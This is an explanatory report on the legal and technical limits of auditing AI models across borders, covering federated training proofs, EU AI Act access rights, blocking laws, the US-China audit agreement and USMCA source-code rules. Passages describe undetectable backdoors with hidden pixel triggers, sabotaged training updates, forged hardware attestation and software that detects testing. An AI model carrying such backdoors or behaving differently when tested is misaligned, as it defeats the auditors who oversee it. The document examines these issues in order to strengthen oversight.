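### Encrypted data and localisation laws

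Google could tell a government that what people typed stayed on their phones when it used the older system. In the new system, phones send encrypted training data to a server. This is no longer federated training by the usual definition, which requires sites to send updates instead of their data. In 2024, Google proposed a broader definition based on users' control over their data and on what outsiders can verify.

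A strict localisation law could forbid uploading encrypted data to a server abroad, even if nobody there can read them, depending on whether it treats encrypted data the same as the original data. Even if the law allowed the upload, the program there would have to decrypt the data to train the model, so the processing would take place abroad.

Google could avoid the problem by placing secure servers in each country, training there and combining only the results. This would add a round of aggregation between countries, and each government would have to decide whether the results could leave the country.

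### Turning legal requirements into checked conditions

A regulator usually wants to know whether a developer followed the rules, which is a broader question than whether a calculation was correct. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) translates some legal requirements into conditions that each site must prove it meets before the aggregator accepts its update. Several of the conditions were inspired by the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

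| Requirement in the AI Act | Condition a hospital would have to prove | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-quality training data | Its model fits the hospital's own data well enough | 80 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Consistent performance over time | Learning a new task has not changed the model too much in the ways that matter for earlier tasks | 542 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Suitability for the place of use | Its update comes from the agreed method of adapting the model to local patients | 640 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

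The researchers tested whether such conditions help by training models on handwritten digits across 100 simulated sites. In two of the 100 rounds, a fifth of the sites sent a sabotaged model that always answered "0". The final model was 49.4% accurate with the data-quality condition and 33.1% without it. Models adapted to each site were 90.5% accurate with the condition and 83.7% without it.

The condition on consistent performance reduced forgetting, but it also lowered accuracy on the newest task to 21.4%, compared with 28.5% when the sites could change the model freely.

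These experiments applied the conditions directly, without cryptographic proofs. The times in the table come from a separate test with five sites. Each proof in that test covered only two to four small images. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of images, a hospital would need more than five hours a round to prove the data-quality condition for 1,000 images of that size, and lung scans are far larger. The sabotage was also crude, and George and colleagues chose the thresholds by repeated experiment. A cleverer attacker might send a harmful update that met the condition.

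PoCoFL also requires the aggregator to prove that it used every update it listed as accepted. The aggregator could still leave an update off the list, unless the sites recorded their submissions in a public log. George and colleagues caution that a proof alone does not make a system lawful.

### False data, broken hardware and planted faults

Both proofs and secure hardware can certify a correct calculation on false data. If Hospital C's scans were mislabelled, it could follow the agreed training procedure and pass every check, including PoCoFL's data-quality condition, because its model would fit the wrong labels. The same condition might reject an update based on correct labels if the images from the old machines were poor.

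George and colleagues reply that hospitals can register a commitment to their data when they join, so that later proofs all refer to the same records. This would make an inspection more useful. A hospital can structure its commitment so that about ten hashes are enough to prove that a single scan belongs to a dataset of 1,000. An auditor could then choose 50 scans at random and have a local radiologist re-read them. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be about 0.5%. Someone would still have to look at patients' scans, but only at 50 of the 1,000, and the hospital could not substitute better scans.

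Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware. Many attacks work by deducing a computation's secrets from side effects such as its timing or memory use. An attacker who extracts the key that signs attestation reports can forge evidence of training that never took place.

Guo and colleagues designed ExclaveFL to withstand such leaks. The signing key stays in a separate security processor, and the protected area contains no secrets that the evidence depends on, so an attacker who read everything in that area still could not forge a record. The design does not protect against someone who physically extracts the key from the chip. Their prototype also offers slightly weaker protection than the full design, because they could not change AMD's software.

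This defence suits hospitals, which train on their own computers and already have access to their scans. It would not be enough for Google, whose system has to keep users' data secret from the company itself. A successful attack on Google's system could expose what people had typed and undermine the evidence. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known limitations.

Deliberately planted faults can also survive an inspection of the finished model. Rizzini and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A backdoor makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret signal. If the signal in a lung scan were a particular pattern across 128 pixels, each slightly lighter or darker than normal, an auditor trying patterns at random would have a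 1 in 2^128 chance of finding it on each attempt. The proof also rules out efficient tests that are better than random guessing.

The finding means that a good test result, even one with a valid proof, cannot rule out a deliberately planted backdoor. It does not apply to ordinary faults. Mislabelled tumours, for example, make a model fail on real patients, and an auditor with enough suitable scans can measure that.

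Rizzini and colleagues conclude that auditors need evidence about the training process as well as tests of the finished model. A developer that had to prove every step could not secretly alter the weights afterwards. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest participant could choose them to suit its purpose. Some systems make participants commit to these numbers in advance or generate them in a way that others can verify. A regulator that wants this protection therefore has to require it before the first round of training.

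## Which authorities can demand access across a border

A regulator can require evidence only from a person or organisation that has to obey it. As well as knowing which country the data are in, the regulator has to find out who can decrypt the data and whether it has legal power over them.

### Location, keys and legal orders

Suppose Hospital B encrypts its 3,000 scans and stores them on a server in its own country. An American cloud company runs the server, but only the hospital has the decryption key.

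| | What it could hand over | Whose orders it has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Encrypted files | US courts and the authorities in Hospital B's country |
| Hospital B | Readable scans | The authorities in its own country |

The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, lets American criminal investigators demand data that a US cloud company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails kept in Ireland. With a warrant, investigators could get Hospital B's encrypted files from its cloud company, but they could not read them without the key, which the hospital holds and would not have to hand over under that warrant. If the hospital let the cloud company manage the key, the same warrant would produce readable scans. A localisation law would not prevent that disclosure, because the files would be on the same server in both cases.

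The CLOUD Act covers only criminal investigations. The lung model's regulator would need a law that gave it power over the company, the hospitals or both.

### What the EU AI Act lets authorities demand

Under the AI Act, the national market surveillance authorities that check whether products sold in the EU follow EU rules can demand access across a border. The Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. For medical AI, the authority is normally the one that already supervises medical devices.

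Article 74(12), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that sells it under its own name, to give the authority "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. The authority can ask only for what it needs to do its job. Where appropriate, it can examine the data remotely through a programming interface or a similar tool.

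Source code is harder to get than training data. Under Article 74(13), the authority has to give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, a part of the Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Office may do this to judge compliance when the company's information is not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

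*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, lists the kinds of access it may request, including the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a company could not use a query limit to keep a test too small. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which would make it harder for the company to study the auditor's questions, as Meta studied Japanese regulators' searches.

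Article 92 does not mention training data, so the AI Office would have to learn about it through its separate power to request documents and information.

Under amendments the European Union adopted in 2026, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. For these systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can demand data sets and source code on the terms of Article 74, and can order a company to retain data that an investigation may need. Its inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. There, they can examine and copy data on any storage medium, but the article does not specify whether that includes files on a foreign server that staff can open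 from the office.

A company that refuses an inspection could face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse. For a company with worldwide turnover of €3.65 billion a year, that would be up to €500,000 a day. It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the riskiest general-purpose models as small, and cites a recommendation to expand this kind of supervision to at least 160 staff by 2030.

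The 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. These dates now apply:

| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Access to data sets and source code (Article 74) and evaluation of general-purpose models (Article 92) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
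| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

National authorities therefore already have the right to see a high-risk system's training data. But the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and authorities can make little use of this right until those rules apply.

The high-risk rules would not apply to the lung model if the company put it on the EU market before August 2028 and never significantly changed its design. A model intended for public hospitals might still have to comply by 2030 if the hospitals count as public authorities.

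### "Full access" to data the company never held

Article 74(12) places the duty on the provider, but the company behind the lung model never had the scans. On one reading, the company only has to hand over what it holds, such as the weights, the training settings and any updates the aggregator kept. If so, a company could avoid showing regulators its training data by choosing federated training.

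The wording better fits a stricter reading, because it covers the data sets "used for the development" of the system, not only those the provider holds. On this reading, the company would have to arrange access to the hospitals' scans and would break the law if it could not.

The authority could not use Article 74(12) directly against the hospitals, because a hospital that only helped to train the model is not its provider. A hospital that also uses the model is a "deployer", which has different duties.

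Contracts could fill the gap. The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider to sign a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The list doesn't include data, but a hospital that trains a model locally is arguably providing a service. The provider could use the agreement to require each hospital to give a regulator access to its scans over a secure connection, or to run the regulator's tests.

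Running tests would fit Article 74(12)'s provision for remote access, but a regulator that received only scores would hardly have full access. A contract would not help if Hospital C's government refused to let a foreign authority see the hospital's scans.

Another amendment could remove evidence of how a provider tested for bias. Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when they cannot detect or correct bias without it. But no other party may access the data, and the provider must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. The provider must record why it needed the data, so a regulator who arrived later could read those reasons but might be unable to repeat the test. The article does not explain how the ban on access by others fits with a regulator's right to full access.

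### Laws that forbid handing data over

Under a blocking rule, a person or company needs permission from the home government before giving data to a foreign authority. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires this for all data stored in China if the recipient is a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for personal information. Both laws took effect in 2021. A company that breaks Article 36 risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of its licence if the consequences are serious.

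Blocking rules and localisation laws reinforce each other. A localisation law keeps the data in China, and Article 36 then controls which authorities can obtain them. Article 36 would not clearly cover a second copy that a company had lawfully kept abroad.

Neither article defines a law enforcement body. The Chinese term can include agencies that enforce regulations as well as the police, so a cautious hospital would probably treat a foreign health regulator as a law enforcement body. A university research team would not be one, so independent researchers could face one fewer obstacle than regulators, though China's rules on exporting data would still apply to them.

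The US Supreme Court decided in 1987, in a case about a French aircraft manufacturer, that a foreign blocking law does not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence. The company may then have to choose which country's law to break, and its choice will probably depend on which country can do it more harm.

The EU also restricts foreign governments' access to data, but less strictly. Under Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, cloud companies must try to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. They can comply with a foreign order that rests on a treaty. Without a treaty, they can comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate. A court there must also be able to review the company's objections and take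 account of interests that EU law protects. If these conditions hold, the company hands over the minimum that the order allows. The GDPR separately limits foreign orders for personal data.

If the lung model's weights were on a European cloud service, a foreign regulator that demanded them from the cloud company might have to meet the conditions in Article 32 of the Data Act. The regulator would do better to ask the model's developer, because Article 32 binds only the cloud company.

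China's rule and the Reserve Bank of India's approval rule for payment data both let a government office decide whether a foreign authority gets access. The Data Act leaves that decision largely to the cloud company, which can apply published conditions. A foreign regulator can design its order to meet those conditions, but it may need an agreement between the two countries to get a government's approval.

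### The dispute over Chinese companies' auditors

The United States and China negotiated such an agreement after a long dispute over access to audit papers. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its inspectors read an auditor's work papers, which record how the auditor checked a company's figures. Chinese companies were raising money in New York, but their auditors in China refused to share their papers, saying Chinese secrecy law forbade it.

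In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding documents. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the PCAOB still could not carry out regular inspections. In March 2020, China added a blocking rule to its Securities Law, which requires the Chinese regulator's consent before anyone sends documents about securities business out of the country.

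A month later, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented sales worth about $300 million. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from carrying out complete inspections. If the PCAOB could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the company's shares. In a 2021 notice, the PCAOB wrote that only "a limited number of foreign jurisdictions" denied it the access it needed (reproduced by Justia, 2021). In December 2021, it named mainland China and Hong Kong as two such jurisdictions.

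The threat affected hundreds of companies. In August 2022, five Chinese state-owned companies began to leave US exchanges voluntarily, according to Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022). The PCAOB then signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it the most detailed agreement the board had reached with China, but only a "first step".

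The PCAOB had set three conditions for complete access:

- It alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors would see complete work papers and could keep information as needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on an audit.

Inspectors could read some sensitive details, such as personal information, without taking copies. PCAOB chair Erica Williams warned that the real test was whether the board would get the same access in practice.

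That test took nine weeks, from September to November 2022. Inspectors examined two firms in Hong Kong that they had picked themselves, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, TMTPost reported. On 15 December, the board concluded that it had complete access and withdrew its findings from the year before. The board credited the "leverage" that Congress had created, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. Later that month, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

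SEC chair Gary Gensler said in his statement that the decision concerned access to the auditors, not the quality of their work, in which inspectors had identified "numerous deficiencies". The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits reviewed. That November, the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Unlike the Reserve Bank of India's bans, this case offers public evidence that access helped a regulator find and punish poor work.

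Access has continued, but American officials have begun to question how good it is. The PCAOB (2026) published a report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm dated 29 January 2026. Two weeks later, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that the board's new members would examine whether there was "robust access" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports suspicions that China may be "gaming" the agreement. In October 2026, the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The agreement therefore still allows inspections, but the board has to keep checking that China honours it.

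### What carries over to AI audits

The PCAOB's three conditions would be useful in almost any AI audit. METR's investigators had to start with transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, but an inspector with sole discretion could have chosen them. Interviews would help establish who labelled Hospital C's scans and how. A regulator could agree to view patients' scans on site without copying them, as the PCAOB's inspectors did with personal information.

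The agreement also shows that a country can give a foreign authority access without repealing its localisation and blocking rules, as China did by permitting access on agreed terms. A similar agreement could give a foreign regulator access to Hospital C's archive.

Financial inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because US rules require auditors to document their work and keep the papers for seven years. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but they can delete a high-risk system's automatic logs after as little as six months, and the Act has no specific rule on keeping updates from federated training. The PCAOB carried out its first complete inspections in China twenty years after it was created, and few AI models would still be in use after such a delay.

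Inspectors also knew what a proper audit involved. Freshfields' *The rise of audits as a regulatory tool for tech* (2025) traces mandatory financial audits to a British law of 1844. By contrast, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Without such standards, a regulator might see every scan and log and still disagree with the company about whether the model had failed.

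The threat of delisting was also unusually strong. The companies wanted American investors, and the Chinese government had reasons to want them to stay listed in the US. An AI regulator's nearest equivalent is a ban on sales, and Italy's attempt to restrict DeepSeek achieved much less. In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, but did not get the answers it had requested, and people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

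The five state-owned companies show another limit. A company with very sensitive records may leave a market rather than open them. Its exit protects investors, who can no longer buy its shares there, but an auditor learns nothing. If the country where the lung model failed were small, the company could withdraw the model at little cost, and the clinics would lose it without finding out why it failed.

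### What independent researchers can demand

All these powers belong to public authorities. However, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives approved researchers access to data. Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to grant similar rights, at least for high-risk systems.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It offers two kinds of access, one of which is for data that are already public, such as posts and view counts. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can apply directly to the platform for these data.

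A researcher who wants a platform's internal data needs approval from the digital regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the work and be able to keep the data secure. The study must concern risks to society in the EU, or what the platform does about them. The researcher must also publish the results free of charge.

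Article 40 addresses a problem that Article 74 of the AI Act leaves open. If a platform does not have access to the requested data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request and must suggest another way to meet it. A similar rule in the AI Act would let the lung model's company admit that it had never held the scans, but would require it to propose an alternative, such as tests at the hospitals.

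Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to request such data, often leaving them with incomplete or unreliable material. In December, it fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act through its blue checkmarks, its advertising database and its obstruction of researchers. The obstruction included terms of service that banned researchers from collecting public data automatically.

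The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, more than a year and a half after the Act had come fully into force. These cases suggest that a legal right to data is of little use until a regulator is ready to enforce it.

Researchers have narrower rights than regulators, but more freedom to publish. They cannot enter a company's offices, demand its source code or fine it for refusing. An authority that obtains training data under the AI Act must keep confidential information secret, while an approved researcher must publish the findings, subject to protections for personal data and trade secrets. If a regulator examined the lung model's training scans, other hospitals might learn only that the regulator had ordered a correction. A researcher could explain the fault in enough detail for those hospitals to check their own models for it.

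But the lung model is not an online platform, so Article 40 does not help anyone who wants to study it. An independent team would need the company's consent, or would have to buy or borrow access to the model and test it on the team's own scans. A permit under the European Health Data Space could eventually give the team patients' records for the test, but not access to the model.

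## Trade rules on data flows and source code

The USMCA (CUSMA in Canada), a trade agreement that took effect in July 2020, limits the powers of the United States, Mexico and Canada over data and software. It stops the three governments from forcing companies to keep most commercial data in the country, so a foreign auditor may find records easier to obtain. But it also stops them from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale, which may prevent an auditor from inspecting the software around a model.

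Suppose the company behind the lung model is American, Hospital B is a private hospital in Canada, and the clinics where the model missed tumours are in Mexico. The Mexican health regulator wants to find out why the model missed them.

### Data flows and local servers

The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) reproduces the agreement's digital trade chapter. Under Article 19.11, a government may not "prohibit or restrict" electronic transfers of information across a border if they are part of a covered company's business. This includes personal information, so Canada could not simply ban Hospital B from sending scans to the American company. Model updates and test scores are also information, so the article protects the exchanges that federated training and federated evaluation depend on.

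A government can still restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective, such as privacy, if the restriction goes no further than necessary and is not disguised protectionism. Under a footnote, a rule fails this test if it treats transfers differently merely because they cross a border, in a way that puts another member's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

The article helps companies more than auditors. If the American company needs to send Hospital B's scans to the Mexican regulator to keep its product on sale, it can argue that the transfer is part of its business. A university team that wanted the same scans for its own study would have a much weaker argument. The article also doesn't require Hospital B to send the scans to anyone.

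Article 19.12 bars a government from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. This seems to rule out even mirroring requirements, because a local copy of the data needs a local server. Mexico would probably breach the article if it required the company to keep a copy of its test records in the country so that inspectors could always reach them.

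Article 19.12 has no public-policy exception of its own, so Mexico would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions (reproduced in International Trade Administration, 2023). These come from the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) agreement on services and cover measures necessary to protect health, among other aims. A health regulator might invoke them successfully, but Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counts only two successes in 48 attempts to use general exceptions of this kind under WTO agreements (*Comments to the United States Trade Representative*, 2025). The group wants all three governments to drop both the data-flow and the localisation rules.

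Public hospitals may be outside these rules. The chapter does not apply to government procurement, or to information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. ITIF complains that all three countries use the procurement exemption to require domestic storage. If Hospital B were publicly run, Canada might be free to require that the hospital's scans stay in the country.

### Source code in the North American and Pacific agreements

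Article 19.16 forbids a government from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member country, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Regulators and courts may still order the owner to preserve the code and hand it over for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

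Canada and Mexico also belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that the remaining countries signed after the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017. Its source-code article, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, protects fewer kinds of software than the USMCA's. The American Action Forum points out that the original partnership's ban on localisation was also milder than the USMCA's because it had an exception for legitimate public policy objectives. The CPTPP kept that exception.

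| | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring local servers | Banned, with only the general exceptions | Banned, with an added exception for public policy objectives |
| Software whose code has protection | All software owned by someone from another member country | Mass-market software only, and none used for critical infrastructure |
| Algorithms | Protected if the source code expresses them | No mention |
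| Access for an investigation or inspection | Allowed | No equivalent exception |
| Requiring changes to the code | No mention | Allowed if the law requires the change |

The lung model is a specialist product for clinics, so the CPTPP article probably would not protect its code, while the USMCA article would. For mass-market software, such as a phone keyboard, the CPTPP could be worse for a regulator than the USMCA. It has no exception for inspections, so the regulator would have to show that its demand was not a condition of sale or use, or rely on the general exceptions.

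Public Citizen objects that the USMCA dropped the clause that lets governments require changes to code. The omission probably matters less than the group suggests, because Article 19.16 restricts only demands to see or receive the code. The Mexican regulator could still order the company to fix the model, and the company's engineers could make the change without showing anyone the code.

### Whether Article 19.16 prevents routine audits

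Public Citizen mainly objects that regulators get access only after "documented harm has been done". A regulator may also struggle to justify an investigation if it cannot see the code first. In a July 2026 letter to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky similarly say the agreement prevents governments from requiring companies to share code "outside of open investigations" (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026).

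In Policy Options, Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, compares the trade rule to a treaty that would stop Health Canada from inspecting how companies make drugs. Rahimian Bajgiran wants regulators to be able to audit, on a regular schedule and without waiting for a complaint, software that sets wages or makes other important decisions.

All three accounts overlook that the exception covers an "inspection" and an "examination" as well as an investigation. Inspections and examinations don't normally require evidence of harm. For example, bank examiners visit healthy banks, and food inspectors visit restaurants where nobody has fallen ill. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, another Canadian criticism, quotes the whole list but still argues that the article could impede regulation.

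Supporters of the article have not shown that the exception is sufficient either. ITIF values the article because it protects intellectual property from forced disclosure, and CSIS lists it among the commitments it thinks the three governments should leave unchanged. Neither discusses how much the exception allows a regulator to do. The CCIA (2025), an association of large technology companies, describes the agreement's digital commitments in general as "sufficiently flexible" for governments to adapt their laws.

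Source code is usually protected on the grounds that a competitor could obtain it if a company were forced to disclose it. That risk is a good reason not to make every developer deposit its code with every government, but it is a weaker objection to inspection in a secure room. The exception already requires safeguards, and under a footnote, disclosure to a regulator does not weaken the code's status as a trade secret.

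The hardest question is what "specific" means. The word probably applies to the whole list, so a regulator would have to identify the product it wanted to inspect. An annual inspection of the lung model could meet that condition. A law requiring every foreign developer to submit its code before selling anything probably could not, even if the government called each review an "examination". Otherwise, any government could avoid the ban by using that label.

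Applied to the Mexican regulator's possible demands, the wording gives these results:

| Demand | Would Article 19.16 permit it? |
|---|---|
| Run test scans through the model | Yes, because this does not require the code |
| See the training data or logs | Yes, because the ban covers only code and algorithms |
| See the model's weights | Probably, though the text does not mention them |
| Inspect the code after the missed tumours | Yes, under the exception |
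| Inspect the code every year without a complaint | Probably, as an "inspection" or "examination" |
| Require all foreign developers to submit code before sale | Probably not |
| Require the company to show its code to independent researchers before sale | No, because the exception covers only regulators and courts |

The critics are therefore right about independent researchers and blanket requirements, but they overstate the limits on regulators. The exception would probably cover a power like the one in the EU AI Act, which lets an authority request a particular system's code if it gives reasons.

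The article also restricts American regulation of American companies less than Warren and Schakowsky suggest, because it protects only software owned by someone from another member country. California could demand code from a Californian company without breaching the article, unless a subsidiary in Canada or Mexico owned the software.

Public Citizen warns that the article could also conflict with US state laws that require audits of hiring software. Whether it does depends on what the audit involves, since an auditor can compare how often the software recommends men and women without seeing any code. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on fairness gaps, making more queries helped much more than having access to a model's internals.

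Access to source code matters more when software can detect that it is being tested. Public Citizen gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, but road tests alone could not show how the software detected the laboratory test. An inspector with the source code could have looked for the instructions that detected it.

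An AI model's code may reveal less than its weights. The code specifies how to run the lung model, but the weights largely determine which scans it flags. A company could argue that its weights are part of an algorithm, which the chapter defines as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". But the article protects an algorithm only when source code expresses it, and developers usually store weights in a separate file of numbers.

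Article 19.16 could also affect the proofs and secure hardware that some federated systems use. An outsider can check Google's keyboard training partly because Google publishes the program. If Mexico made publication a condition for selling any foreign model trained this way, it would be demanding source code. A company could still publish its program voluntarily.

Nobody can yet say which reading a trade panel would accept. ICPA's *Digital Trade* (2026), a tracker run by an association of trade-compliance professionals, had found no completed panel report on any part of the digital chapter by 18 October 2026.

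### Storage abroad in return for access

A separate chapter, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Financial Services* (2023), covers banks, insurers and payment companies. Article 17.18 bans local-storage requirements only while the country's financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the data abroad. This access must include records that a contractor, such as a cloud company, stores for the financial company.

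If regulators lack that access, the government must, where practicable, give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. It can then require the company to keep its data in the country or in another country where regulators have access. The US Treasury proposed this compromise in 2016, and the rule makes it binding. The rule would forbid an order like India's on payment data as long as regulators could reach the records abroad.

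Canada has put the rule into practice. The Canada Gazette (2020), the government's official journal, says that all federally regulated financial institutions previously had to keep copies of certain records in Canada. The new law exempted the branches and subsidiaries of American and Mexican institutions. If the financial regulator thinks it lacks the required access to an institution's records, it can order the institution to keep copies in Canada. The institution must comply without delay, or the regulator can fine it. The government can also define by regulation what counts as immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access.

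Canada's regulator must also order copies of records to be kept in Canada if the finance minister decides that the national interest requires it, even if the regulator can already access the records abroad. Article 17.18 does not include this ground, so Canada might have to justify such an order under another part of the agreement, such as the exception for measures that protect financial stability.

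Health and other non-financial regulators have no equivalent right. If the Mexican regulator could not access the American company's test records, Article 19.12 would still stop Mexico from requiring a local copy, unless a general exception applied.

### How the financial rule would work for AI

A similar rule for AI could bar countries from requiring a developer to store its logs, weights and test results locally, as long as the countries' regulators had full access to them. "Direct" and "complete" access would let an inspector search the company's own records, which METR's investigators could not do at OpenAI.

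The rule would work well for records that the developer controls, but less well for the scans used to train the lung model, because the company never had them. The Mexican regulator might argue that access should include Hospital B's archive because the hospital is the company's contractor. Even if the company accepted this, it could not produce a copy of the scans in Mexico without the hospital's consent. Article 17.18 also lets governments protect personal data, so Canada could insist on safeguards before anyone viewed a patient's records.

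In federated training, even a right to "complete" access would not give auditors updates that nobody had kept. An AI rule would have to require developers and hospitals to keep specified records from the start, which Article 17.18 does not do.

The financial rule also relies on existing supervision. It covers financial institutions and other suppliers that a regulator licenses, registers or authorises, so a regulator that loses access can threaten their permission to operate. Medical AI usually needs approval too, but in many countries a company can offer a general-purpose chatbot without a licence. The promise binds only the countries that sign it, so it would not override a blocking rule like China's.

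Permanent access can also alarm companies. CSIS describes a Mexican tax law, in force since April 2026, that requires digital platforms to give the government real-time access to their data, including user information. The access is meant only for tax purposes, but CSIS criticises the law for lacking independent oversight and clear limits on other uses. An AI rule modelled on Article 17.18 would therefore need limits on who could open the records and why. Independent researchers would need separate rights from governments to see them.

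### American policy since 2023

The USMCA's digital rules once seemed likely to spread. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* describes the rules in the two agreements as the most detailed proposals in earlier WTO talks on electronic commerce. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew its support for WTO proposals on free data flows, localisation and source code, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies.

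Negotiators then left those subjects out of the draft they published in July 2024. In March 2026, 67 WTO members adopted an interim route towards bringing the agreement into effect. ITIF calls the text a much weaker version of the USMCA chapter because it neither bans localisation nor guarantees free data flows. An auditor could not rely on the agreement to get data out of a country, but it creates no new protection for source code.

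Since 2025, the Trump administration has pressed other countries to loosen their digital rules. In a July 2025 joint statement with the United States, Indonesia promised to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data from Indonesia to the United States. In March 2026, the US Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers named Canada's plans for a "sovereign cloud" for the first time, according to Rahimian Bajgiran. Canada had asked suppliers in August 2025 how it could keep government data in the country, with providers that foreign governments could not compel to disclose it. ICPA thinks the plan probably falls under the USMCA's exemption for procurement, so the United States may be objecting to something the agreement allows.

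Trade pressure can lead a government to change a law even when no trade panel has ruled against it. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would repeal its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on large American companies, and the repeal became law in March 2026. No panel had decided whether the tax broke the agreement. A government considering a new audit law might likewise abandon it to avoid tariffs, even if Article 19.16 would have permitted the law.

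### The 2026 review of the agreement

The three USMCA governments had to decide on 1 July 2026 whether to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The United States refused to renew it "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement and all its digital rules remain in force. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* explains that the countries will now review the agreement every year until they agree to extend it or it expires on 1 July 2036.

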